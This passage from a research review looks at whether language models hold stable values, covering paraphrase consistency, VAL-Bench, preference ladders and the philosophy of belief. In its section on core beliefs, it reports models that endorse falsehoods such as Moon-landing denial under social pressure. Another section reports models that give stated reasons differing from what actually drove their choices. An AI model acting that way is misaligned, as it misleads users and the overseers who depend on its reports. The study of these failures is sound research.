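Low correlations are weaker evidence if models are bad at reporting confidence. Asking for a report can also change the behavior under study. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that models gave up their stated beliefs sooner under persuasion when researchers asked how confident they were. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a test that applies however much a model generally tends to defer. On average, a model should not give way to challenges more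 often when its confidence is high than when it is low. A model that is uncertain about euthanasia and sure about murder should be easier to persuade on euthanasia.

Du and colleagues also had a second copy of each model argue against the first copy's choices. After one round, Llama-3-8B had changed its decision in 91.9% of the scenarios. This could reflect well on the model if the arguments were good, but the researchers did not compare them with empty objections, so the model may change its decision whenever it is challenged, however weak the challenge.

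The results for small models thus mostly count against the uncertainty explanation. It may fit larger and newer models better. In the clinical cases discussed earlier, recent models responded much more to the ethical content than to the wording, as we would expect if they were uncertain.

The evidence on "undecided" options is mixed. GPT-4o always chose neutrality between nationalities when Khan and colleagues allowed it. But when Moore and colleagues let models abstain on controversial topics, the models' consistency hardly changed. If forced choices had caused most of the instability, the option to abstain should have reduced it more.

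### Even-handedness as a value

A model may also avoid a fixed verdict because its developer trained it not to take sides. OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the Model Spec. The February 2025 version included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained a related restraint. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

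Even-handedness can be a lasting value. A good moderator of a debate on euthanasia cares about being fair to both sides and letting the audience decide. If someone forces the moderator to answer "yes" or "no", the choice may depend on something trivial and reveal little about the moderator's values. A model with the same commitment could give unstable answers to forced choices on contested questions even if its refusal to take a side is entirely stable. Moore also told Stanford HAI that we often don't want models to be perfectly consistent, because they should represent a range of ideas.

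*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) measures how consistent models are when asked to argue opposite sides of a controversy. The researchers took about 115,000 controversies from Wikipedia and had another model write a pair of prompts for each. For example, one prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the other asks why it believes they are a necessary part of development. A third model scored how well the two responses agreed, from 0 for contradiction to 100 for full agreement. Neutral responses and double refusals counted as consistent, and refusing only one prompt scored 50.

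| Model | Consistency score | Refused one prompt only | Refused both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 42.9 | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 26.4 | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 19.5 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, base version | 7.4 | 0.3% | 0% |

Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, but refusals explain little of Claude Sonnet 4's lead over GPT-5. Under the scoring rules, refusals contributed less than 7 of Claude Sonnet 4's 68 points. In another 15% of its pairs, both responses cited too little information to answer, which may have added more points. Even so, the model must often have taken a similar position in response to both prompts, or a neutral one.

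An uncertain model should score well here, because both of its responses would describe the issue as hard. GPT-5's low scores therefore count against the idea that it was expressing uncertainty. It usually argued for whichever side the prompt named.

But a low score needn't mean that GPT-5 lacked values. A model with a rule to present perspectives from any point of the spectrum would help each user argue for their side, much as a debate coach can help two opposing teams without contradicting themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts ask why "you believe" the claim, and a careful coach would point out that the belief isn't their own. A base model with no such rule scored lowest of all by continuing the text as the prompt suggested. A low VAL-Bench score therefore can't show whether a model is committed to helping all sides, as GPT-5 may be, or has no commitments, like the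 base model.

Even-handedness, like a desire to please the user, could be used to explain any result. The rule about objectivity predicts balanced answers and a high score on VAL-Bench, while the rule about presenting any perspective predicts one-sided answers and a low score. A tester who chose one prediction in advance could check whether the model argues equally well for both sides, chooses a neutral option when it can, and stops being neutral when the question is settled. A model that defended murder as willingly as its prohibition would not be even-handed in the intended sense.

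### When the question is settled

Models give conflicting answers even to some questions that have correct answers. Uncertainty and even-handedness are poor explanations for instability on settled questions, because a model has no good reason to be undecided about whether murder is wrong or what two plus two equals.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. The researchers reworded each question and checked automatically that the meaning had not changed. People then reviewed about 1,250 of the rewordings and agreed that 92% to 98% had exactly the same meaning as the originals. The researchers removed random sampling so that only the wording could change a model's answer.

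Rewording typically changed a model's overall accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, but this average hid larger changes on individual questions. On one set of factual questions, the researchers compared a small Qwen model's results on the original wording with its most common result for each question across all wordings. Accuracy was the same even though the result differed for 23% of the questions, because equal numbers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In the least stable case, a model's results conflicted across wordings for more than 47% of the questions. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more stable.

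The results for GPT-4.1, the most accurate model on the harder factual set, suggest that inconsistency comes partly from ignorance, since a model that is guessing can easily change its answer when the wording changes. GPT-4.1 answered only 38% of those questions correctly in their original wording, and its results conflicted on about 30% of them. On advanced mathematics problems, it was right 94% of the time, and its results conflicted on about 8%. The comparison is rough because responses to the factual questions could be correct, incorrect or missing, and so could conflict in more ways.

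Llama-3.1-8B shows how abstaining can produce consistency. On a sample of the same factual questions, it declined to answer about 95% of the time, and on the full set its results conflicted for only 4% of questions. A model that reliably said "I'm undecided" about euthanasia would look just as consistent.

These findings weaken the argument that a model has no values if its answers are unstable. If conflicting answers to paraphrased questions proved that a model has no view on euthanasia, then solving a math problem in one wording and failing it in another would prove that it has no mathematical knowledge. Faghih and colleagues give a more plausible explanation, which is that the model has some relevant knowledge but doesn't always use it.

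Mathematics differs from contested questions, though, because we can use the correct answer to identify some of a model's responses as mistakes. When a model answers both "yes" and "no" to a question about euthanasia, we have no answer key for determining which response departs from its real view, or whether it has one.

### Commitments under pressure

People keep some beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them. Someone who loses a debate with a flat-Earther, for example, doesn't usually start to doubt that the Earth is round. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models also protect some beliefs this way by trying to talk them out of five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

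The researchers appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticized its style of argument, but they offered no evidence against the claims. They held five separate conversations with each model about each claim, and counted the model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment in any of the five.

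All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, usually within three to eight turns. In February 2026, the team tested eight successors. An earlier supplement by Sokol and colleagues reported that three of them, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, had resisted on all five claims. Claude Opus 4.6 named the manipulation step by step, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended the conversation. The paper's October 2026 version reports that these models also gave way once the researchers combined skeptical arguments with criticism of how the models were arguing.

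Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models defended even basic facts as people defend contested claims, holding out while they had a rebuttal and giving in when they ran out. None kept a belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument against it. The researchers treat this as evidence that the five claims were not core beliefs under the conditions they tested, but not as proof that the models have no core beliefs.

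This is a more serious failure than wavering on euthanasia, because no reasonable doubt explains it. But it took a long, hostile conversation to produce, whereas reordering the options can be enough to change a survey answer. The paper also doesn't report how often the models gave in, and it treats suspending judgment like endorsing a falsehood. According to the supplement, GPT-5.2 assigned the Moon landings a probability of 50% after accepting that it couldn't verify its own training. A philosophy student might make the same concession in a seminar on skepticism and still treat the landings as fact in a history essay. To learn whether the model had lost the belief, one would have to see what it did with the fact next, for instance when asked for a timeline of space exploration.

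Some models also recovered. Gemini 3 Pro agreed that evolution is false, then withdrew the statement under further pressure and acknowledged that it had contradicted the scientific consensus. If a commitment returns without new evidence for it, whatever produced it may have persisted through the lapse.

GPT-5.2 conceded during a test of whether resistance depends on persona. According to the supplement, the model had resisted the original arguments in its default state. It gave way on the Moon landings after the researchers instructed it to be "friendly". Sokol and colleagues take this to mean that its earlier firmness was a rhetorical habit. On the state reading, the default persona is committed to accuracy and the friendly one puts agreement first. A test of one model on one claim can't show which interpretation is right.

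The experiment is also limited as evidence about values because Sokol and colleagues left out moral claims and did not put people through the same conversations. A model that gives up a fact to please someone may rank agreement above accuracy, which is indirect evidence about its values. But this doesn't show whether the same pressure would make the model say that murder is acceptable.

### Who decides what is settled

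All of these comparisons need a way to tell settled questions from contested ones. Moore and colleagues relied on GPT-4 to make this distinction and then asked people to check its labels. The annotators called 77% of the sets of questions labeled controversial controversial, but also 46% of those labeled uncontroversial. For the American topics, the figures were 79% and 55%. The labels therefore matched human opinion only loosely, which may have blurred the difference between the two groups.

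Many of the uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, national parks and American cuisine, were also uncontroversial because little is at stake. By contrast, informed people agree that murder is wrong even though the question matters a great deal. Scherrer and colleagues' clear cases are better for this purpose, because whether to hit a pedestrian is a serious moral question with an obvious answer.

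Developers face the same problem when they write rules on even-handedness. A model can't decide when to stop being neutral without some view of which questions are open, and people disagree about that too. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* criticized OpenAI for implying that the "important context" of an issue can be separated from the controversy. Moore raised the broader question of who should decide which values models have.

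Researchers could partly solve this problem by asking informed people from several countries the same questions before testing any models, and measuring how much they disagree. That would replace the two categories with a scale and keep testers from calling a question contested just because models answer it inconsistently. If uncertainty explains the instability, a model's odds on each question should move toward 50–50 as human disagreement grows, and stay the same when only the wording changes. If its answers swing from a firm "yes" to a firm "no" with the wording, human disagreement about the question doesn't justify the inconsistency.

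## Whether an attributed value predicts new choices and conduct

A model might give the same answer to the euthanasia question a hundred times without having any value that bears on it. At a temperature near zero, for example, a model repeats almost any answer, even an arbitrary one. New questions test for a value better than repetition does. If a model says "yes" because it gives great weight to people's control over their own lives, it should also tend to support a patient who refuses a feeding tube or an adult who turns down a blood transfusion. If it has only learned to say "yes" to questions about euthanasia, that answer wouldn't help predict what it says about the feeding tube or the transfusion.

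On the trait reading, priorities estimated from one set of choices should predict choices on other subjects and in other settings, once averaging has removed the noise. On the state reading, they should predict well within the context or persona where the tester measured them and less well elsewhere. On the no-stable-value view, they should predict little beyond questions that closely resemble the originals. All three views allow for accurate predictions on very similar questions, so the informative tests change the options, the task, or what the model has to do.

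### A ladder of better and worse outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend to better and worse versions of the same outcome. They started with outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used to fit utilities. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, which gave seven tiers with the original in the middle. In an example from the lab's slides, the lowest tier is a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes, the middle tier is a person being happy for ten minutes, and the top tier is the most intense happiness of that person's life.

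A model that prefers A to B should also prefer A+ to B, where A+ has more of what makes A good. If the model prefers A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A, its preferences are circular.

The researchers started with 146 ladders and kept the 100 that passed checks in which another model, GPT-5.5, had to recover the intended order of the tiers. They then tested 16 model configurations in two ways. When the models compared two tiers of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. The models also compared each tier with 30 fixed outside options, such as saving an alligator from death. Each pair had 20 trials, 10 in each order. This produced a curve of seven win rates for every ladder and outside option. The win rate should never fall as the tier rises, but only 59.5% of the curves met that standard. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for instance, chose human happiness over the alligator less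 often at the fourth tier than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

The table gives the results for the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Curves that never fell: reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a significant rise: reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
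| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

With reasoning, every model except GLM-4.5 Hybrid had a larger share of curves that never fell. Size mattered less. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-size GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and even Nano with reasoning scored higher than GPT-5.4 without it. This conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, although three models from one family are too few to settle the matter. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which Ajayi and colleagues suggest might itself make the small models more coherent.

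### Chance reversals and flat curves

A curve can fall even if a model's preferences contain no circle. Suppose a model is exactly indifferent between an outside option and all seven tiers of a ladder, so that its true win rate is 50% throughout. In 20 trials it might choose the ladder outcome 11 times at one tier and 9 times at the next, and the curve falls. If the trials are independent, the probability that the curve never falls is

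P = Σ C(20, k<sub>1</sub>) × C(20, k<sub>2</sub>) × … × C(20, k<sub>7</sub>) / 2<sup>140</sup>

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to get k wins in 20 trials, and the sum covers every set of seven counts with k<sub>1</sub> ≤ k<sub>2</sub> ≤ … ≤ k<sub>7</sub>. If the counts never tied, only one of their 5,040 possible orders would rise all the way, which gives a probability of 0.02%. Ties count as passing and raise the figure to about 0.18%, or 1 in 560. An indifferent model would therefore fail on nearly every curve.

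A model with a real and rising preference can also fail by chance. If its true win rate rises from 50% at one tier to 55% at the next, the observed rate will fall about 32% of the time with 20 trials at each tier. Every curve has six steps where a chance fall could occur.

Two of the study's statistics partly answer this worry. Ajayi and colleagues fitted each curve with the closest line that moves in only one direction, and it explained 93.2% of the variation on average. Most falls were therefore small relative to the curve's overall movement. A steadily falling curve would also score well on that measure, so the researchers added the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which tests for a rise. They found a significant rise in 77.2% of curves, compared with roughly 5% expected by chance, so most of the curves can't have come from indifferent models. But a curve can rise significantly and still dip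 by chance along the way, so neither statistic establishes that the dips were larger than sampling error. The researchers describe a more direct check, which counts neighboring tiers that are in the wrong order and have non-overlapping confidence intervals, but they leave it out of their headline results.

These calculations assume independent trials, but Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero. The 10 runs in each order therefore provide little more information than one run, and most win rates will be close to 0%, 50% or 100%. The sampling error in the formula mostly disappears, so the 0.18% figure doesn't apply to this experiment. The result for an indifferent model depends on how it breaks ties. If small details of wording decide each answer as though by coin toss, the win rate at each tier has a one-quarter chance of being 0%, a one-half chance of being 50% and a one-quarter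 chance of being 100%. About 3% of curves would then never fall. If the model breaks every tie by answering "A", its win rate is 50% at every tier and all of its curves pass.

A temperature of zero also exaggerates small differences. If the probability of choosing the ladder outcome falls from 0.51 to 0.49 between two tiers in both orders, the win rate can drop from 100% to 0%. This reversal is repeatable, so it isn't sampling error, but it reflects only a tiny change in the model's preference. For the same reason, the win rates near 0 and 1 that Ajayi and colleagues take as decisive commitments may reflect mild preferences. Temperature zero also affects the significance test, which counts ten copies of one answer as ten pieces of evidence.

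Flat curves pose the opposite problem, since a model that ignores the tiers completely will pass. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found models that often behave this way. On one workplace dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs with each order of the options. It favored the same letter in both orders in 61% of 18 dilemmas through a command-line client, 39% through the developer's programming interface, and 22% with reasoning enabled.

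Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer in the ladder study, had many flat curves. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves never fell but only 58.0% rose significantly, so at least 22% neither fell nor detectably rose. Some of these may be reasonable, since a model that would always rather save an alligator than give someone ten minutes of happiness should choose the alligator at every tier. But reasoning lowered the share of curves with a significant rise for all six models in the table, so some of reasoning's apparent benefit may come from flatter curves rather than from better-ordered preferences.

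A further test in the study addresses prediction directly. The researchers fitted each model's choices on 80% of the pairings of a tier with an outside option, using

log-odds of choosing the ladder outcome = α + β(t − 4) + γ<sub>c</sub>

Here t is the tier, β is the effect of moving up one tier, and γ<sub>c</sub> allows for how attractive each outside option is. The researchers then used the formula to predict choices on the remaining 20%. Given one trial where the model chose the ladder outcome and one where it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability of that choice 91.8% of the time. With the tier labels shuffled, that fell to 66.4%. The tier significantly improved predictions for 95.1% of model-ladder combinations.

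By this measure, preferences extend to new choices even when a curve dips. But the base version of GLM-4.5 passed on 99% of its ladders, although only 10.1% of its curves never fell. A model could pass just by preferring cheerful wording, so passing is weaker evidence of a value than it seems.

The failure rate also varied by subject. With reasoning on, 89% of the curves about life and species never fell, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which would fit the idea that contested questions produce less stable answers. The evidence is weak, though, because four ladders cover life and species, three cover personal freedom, and only one covers religion.

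### Several rankings in one model

Circular preferences can also arise from mixing several consistent rankings, as they do in elections. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but overall the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this explanation on seven open models. The models chose between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, which included judging jokes and deciding whom a runaway car should kill. They found more circular preferences than any single ranking with independent noise could produce, even when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed. They then fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of up to five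 rankings to some of the pairs. In most cases, the mixture predicted the models' choices on the remaining pairs at least as well as the single ranking did.

This favors the state reading over a trait reading with only one ranking per model, but the answer differs between models. In the moral dilemmas, the mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of almost five equally common rankings, while one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B. That ranking mostly protected children and pregnant women.

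Separate rankings needn't reflect separate values, either. Describing the models' answers to some factual questions also took several rankings. In two of DeepSeek-R1's rankings of American cities by population, Denver came third, while in its most common ranking it came 41st out of 50. That difference isn't evidence that the model contains personas with different values. The mixture also treats the choice of ranking as random, so it can't predict which one the model will follow next. To support the state reading, a tester would have to find a context or persona that determines which ranking the model follows.

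### Stated principles and stated reasons

A model can also state a general principle and then choose against it in a particular case. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions about matters such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, each in 10 paraphrased versions. They then gave the models specific scenarios in which each option corresponded to one of two competing principles. The share of answers that favored a principle differed between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took sides in the scenarios but gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, so the researchers couldn't calculate a gap for it.

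Some of these gaps aren't inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to have an autonomous car swerve into one person to avoid five, but refused to swerve when that would kill two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a departure from the stated principle, but someone can accept one death to save five without accepting two. In another case, the general question was whether *people* care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. The answer is a belief about people, which doesn't commit the model to any choice of its own.

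In the same example, the model chose the more attractive partner when it played Peter and the richer one when it played Kate, whose looks and income were the same as Peter's. Its justification for Kate's choice cited compatibility and long-term stability but not gender, the only thing that had changed.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured how often a model's stated reason matches what drives its choice. They asked four models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two drugs, policies or software products, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. From 400 problems per theme, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

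log-odds of choosing A = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ β<sub>f</sub> d<sub>f</sub>

Here d<sub>f</sub> is A's advantage over B on attribute f, in steps, and β<sub>f</sub> is that attribute's weight. For example, if drug A is two steps better on efficacy, with a weight of 1.0, and one step worse on safety, with a weight of 1.2, the contributions are 2.0 and −1.2. If nothing else differs and β<sub>0</sub> is zero, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.8, so the model should choose A about 69% of the time. Efficacy is the main driver because its contribution is larger in magnitude.

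On new problems, these weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named matched the estimated driver only 61.0% of the time. About half of the mismatches probably occurred because the formula predicted the wrong choice. Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the predicted choice, while a model will usually name an attribute that favors the option it actually picked. Other mismatches involved near-ties between the top two attributes. When Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the actual choice instead, models named a different attribute in 42% of the cases where the top two were closest in importance, but in only 11% of those where one clearly dominated.

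The researchers also removed attributes from the problems to see which ones mattered. In 314 cases where the stated and estimated drivers differed, removing the estimated driver changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the stated one changed it 36.0% of the time. The estimated weights were therefore a better guide to what mattered than the model's own report. Some choices might have changed even if nothing had been removed, since two answers to the same problem agreed only about 73% of the time across different orderings or repeated samples.

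So a priority may lie behind a model's choice even when the model explains that choice falsely. A tester who relied on the models' explanations would have missed priorities that predicted four out of five new choices. But those priorities came from artificial problems that always used the same four attributes, and Freedman and Toni describe them as local and probabilistic tendencies.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

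In every test so far, a model has had to pick an option. If a model really prefers one outcome to another, we might also expect it to work harder to bring that outcome about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

The researchers first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to forced choices about countries, religions, animal species and public policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. A preference for larger numbers could explain part of this success, because the outcomes in the first three domains were numbers of lives saved. It can't explain all of it, because accuracy was still 92.1% in the fourth domain, public policies.

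The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was tied to.

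Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons. The 95% confidence interval, from 48.7% to 53.6%, is consistent with no effect or a small one. The result didn't change when the gap in utility was larger or when the models reasoned before writing essays. The models' work was no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with no stated outcome.

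The models could have written better. When the researchers added an appeal to perform well, the entry won 76.8% of the time. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task rather than "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. When winning would fund a harmful cause, the entry won only 40.5% of the time against one with no cause attached. That figure probably understates the effect of harmful causes on conduct, because the researchers excluded cases where the model refused to write.

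The fitted rankings didn't affect how well the models wrote, but harmful causes did. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, which suggests that training can produce priorities, possibly including an aversion to harm, that guide conduct as well as answers. The result casts the most doubt on the more surprising preferences that forced choices seem to reveal, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

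A null result is hard to interpret if the models didn't treat the incentive as real. In an online discussion of the study, *do llms have desires*, one commenter said it is hard to keep a scenario realistic while telling a model that lives depend on its essay. One of the researchers replied that more explicit prompts risk cueing the model about how it should behave. A model may also treat a better essay as unlikely to change what the sponsor does, so even a real preference would give it no reason to try harder. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, addresses a similar problem by asking models for their probabilities as well as their choices, then estimating the preferences that best explain both.

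Other kinds of conduct do vary with the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persist in an agentic task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. Preferences therefore seem to show up more readily in what a model recommends, refuses or keeps working on than in the quality of its prose.

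### What the gap means for each view

Defenders of the no-stable-value view can say that a ranking with no influence beyond the questions that produced it is only a habit of answering. Interpretationists have particular reason to agree, since such a ranking explains so little behavior. This argument differs from the one based on unstable answers, however. The rankings in Zhou and Ackerman's study were stable enough to predict more than nine in ten new choices, so wording and noise can't account for them, but they didn't influence the models' work. The argument also applies only to preferences shown to lack such influence, and the effect of harmful causes shows that some priorities have it.

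On the trait reading, a preference can be real without acting as an incentive. A conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well whichever one benefits. If post-training gives models a lasting tendency to do each task as well as the user asks, appeals for effort should affect their performance but the prize should not, as Zhou and Ackerman found. But to be more than a pattern of answers, the preference must then guide some other conduct. A fairer test would let the model distribute the money itself.

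The state reading treats answering questions and writing essays as different contexts, so a defender would not expect one ranking to govern both. Consistent with this, *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) found that models' value profiles carried over fairly well from ratings to choices between conflicting options, but less well to text that the models wrote spontaneously. Still, the state reading requires a value in each context. Zhou and Ackerman found that the outcomes on offer made no difference to the models when they wrote essays, and found no sign that the models then had a different ranking from the one in the forced choices.

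Games provide better evidence for values in a particular kind of conduct. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which a player's own gain conflicts with the group's, such as sharing a resource that overuse can exhaust. They used the models' moves to estimate how much weight each player gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated habits of decision-making, including how far ahead the model planned and how often it repeated its last move. Without that step, a model that overuses the resource because it plans only one round ahead would look selfish.

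Abels and colleagues measured models' preferences with 15 standard choice tasks from economics and psychology, but these preferences didn't consistently predict how the models played games. A formula fitted to one game did help predict moves in the others, so something carried over between games that the standard tasks had missed. The researchers had instructed the models to play 24 personas with different priorities, such as concern for the environment, and the estimates broadly followed those instructions. What carried over may therefore have belonged largely to the assigned persona, as the state reading would predict, although a defender of the trait reading could call it the model's real priorities, poorly measured by the standard tasks.

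## How much consistency attribution requires

A model can look consistent on one measure and inconsistent on another. In Ajayi and colleagues' study, models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3% of the time, but only 59.5% of their curves never fell. Whether such a model has a real preference depends on how much coherence a preference needs. Philosophers were debating that question about people long before language models existed.

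### How coherent a mind has to be

Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can't work out what the speaker's sentences mean without knowing what she believes, and vice versa. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together and that the simplest ones are mostly true. The interpreter can give up any particular guess about the speaker's beliefs, but Davidson thought interpretation was impossible without this general assumption.

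Suppose a model says that euthanasia is morally acceptable but answers "no" when asked whether it is right to end a patient's life at the patient's request. A charitable interpreter would look for a reading that makes both answers consistent. Perhaps the model took "right" to mean "required", and a few more questions could test that. But if the model reverses its answer when "No" is listed before "Yes", the interpreter has no such reading to try.

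Davidson allowed for some irrationality. In one of his examples, a person grows a beautiful flower to lure a neighbor into the garden, and the neighbor longs to see it. The first person's desire causes the neighbor's but isn't a reason for it. Davidson suggested that attitudes can affect each other this way within one mind, if we think of the mind as loosely divided into parts. A model that favors euthanasia in essays and opposes it in news articles might be divided like this. An option's position also causes an answer without being a reason for it, but position isn't an attitude, so a divided mind doesn't explain its influence.

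It is less clear how much irrationality Davidson allowed. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, quotes him as requiring "a large degree of rationality and consistency" but also as doubting that anything could convince us that someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a at the same time. Cherniak objects that the second standard is far stricter than the first, and that people do sometimes have circular preferences. The difference matters for language models because the rare cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found in the largest models are compatible with the first standard but not the second.

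Any real thinker has limited time and memory, so nobody can draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs or find every contradiction among them. Cherniak's own standard therefore requires an agent only to attempt some of the actions that suit its beliefs and desires, and to eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arise. An agent that tolerated every inconsistency would be unpredictable, because it might always act on a contrary belief. But if an agent had to eliminate all of them, no person would qualify, and anyone who tried would neglect more urgent things.

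Cherniak adds that an agent must also avoid doing too many things that don't suit its beliefs and desires. Without this condition, a creature that acted at random would eventually do enough to fit any desire. For example, a model that answers euthanasia questions by coin toss will side with the patient about half the time and against the patient the rest.

He also rejects the theory that an agent believes whatever it would affirm. That theory requires no connection between a belief and anything else the agent concludes or does, so it can't explain how we predict people's behavior. A survey that infers a model's values directly from its answers comes close to the same mistake.

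Dennett had asked how we should choose a minimum standard if we settled for less than perfection. Cherniak replies that the standard depends on the particular agent's psychology, including which inferences it finds easy and which of its beliefs it considers together. People recall different beliefs in different situations, so they may never notice that two of them conflict. Missing an obvious inference is a worse failure when all the relevant beliefs are in mind at once.

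*Criteria of Rationality and the Problem of Logical Sloth* (1991) argues that rationality requires us at least to remove incoherencies once someone points them out, but that this requirement gives no grounds for condemning a refusal to look for them. This suggests judging a language model's inconsistency across conversations differently from its inconsistency within one. If a model approves of euthanasia in one conversation and condemns it in another, it normally had no access to either answer when it produced the other. If it does both in one conversation, the first answer is in the text it is processing when it produces the second. By the paper's standard, a model fails only if it keeps both answers when both are in that text.

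A tester could therefore show a model its conflicting answers about euthanasia and ask which one it stands by. A single choice would prove little, since the model's weights don't change and the contradiction can return in the next conversation. The tester could repeat the exercise in 50 new conversations, varying which answer appears first. If the model keeps "yes" in 48 of them, it has a lasting tendency to favor "yes". If it always keeps the answer shown last, it has a way of removing contradictions but no view on euthanasia.

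### Between having a value and lacking it

Cherniak asks what an agent must do to have beliefs at all, whereas the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks when we should say that someone has a particular belief. He argues that this question sometimes has no yes-or-no answer. Schwitzgebel (2000) proposes in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that to believe something is to match a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions we associate with that belief. A person who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, to look there when she wants one, and to feel surprised if the fridge is empty. Someone can have many of these dispositions and lack others.

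In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend at lunch, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she sees through his excuses. She is equally sure of opposite things at lunch and that night, so it would be wrong to call her 60% confident that he smokes. Schwitzgebel places her between believing and not believing. We could know everything about how she is disposed to act, think and feel and still have no simple answer to whether she believes he smokes, and he thinks there would be no further fact to find.

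This description suits a model that firmly says "yes" to euthanasia under some wordings and "no" under others. A better example is a model whose weights researchers edited so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Chalmers notes that the edited model would also advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't continue "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. It had some of the dispositions that go with a belief about where the tower is, but not others.

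Schwitzgebel doesn't count every deviation from a stereotype against the belief. A man who keeps quiet about his beer because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb, still believes he has beer. We might similarly excuse a model that opposes euthanasia because a user told it to play a priest, or that picks "No" because a forced choice doesn't let it state its conditions. We can't excuse a model whose answer changes with the order of the options. Other cases fall in between, such as when a model ghostwrites for a user and has to guess the user's opinions.

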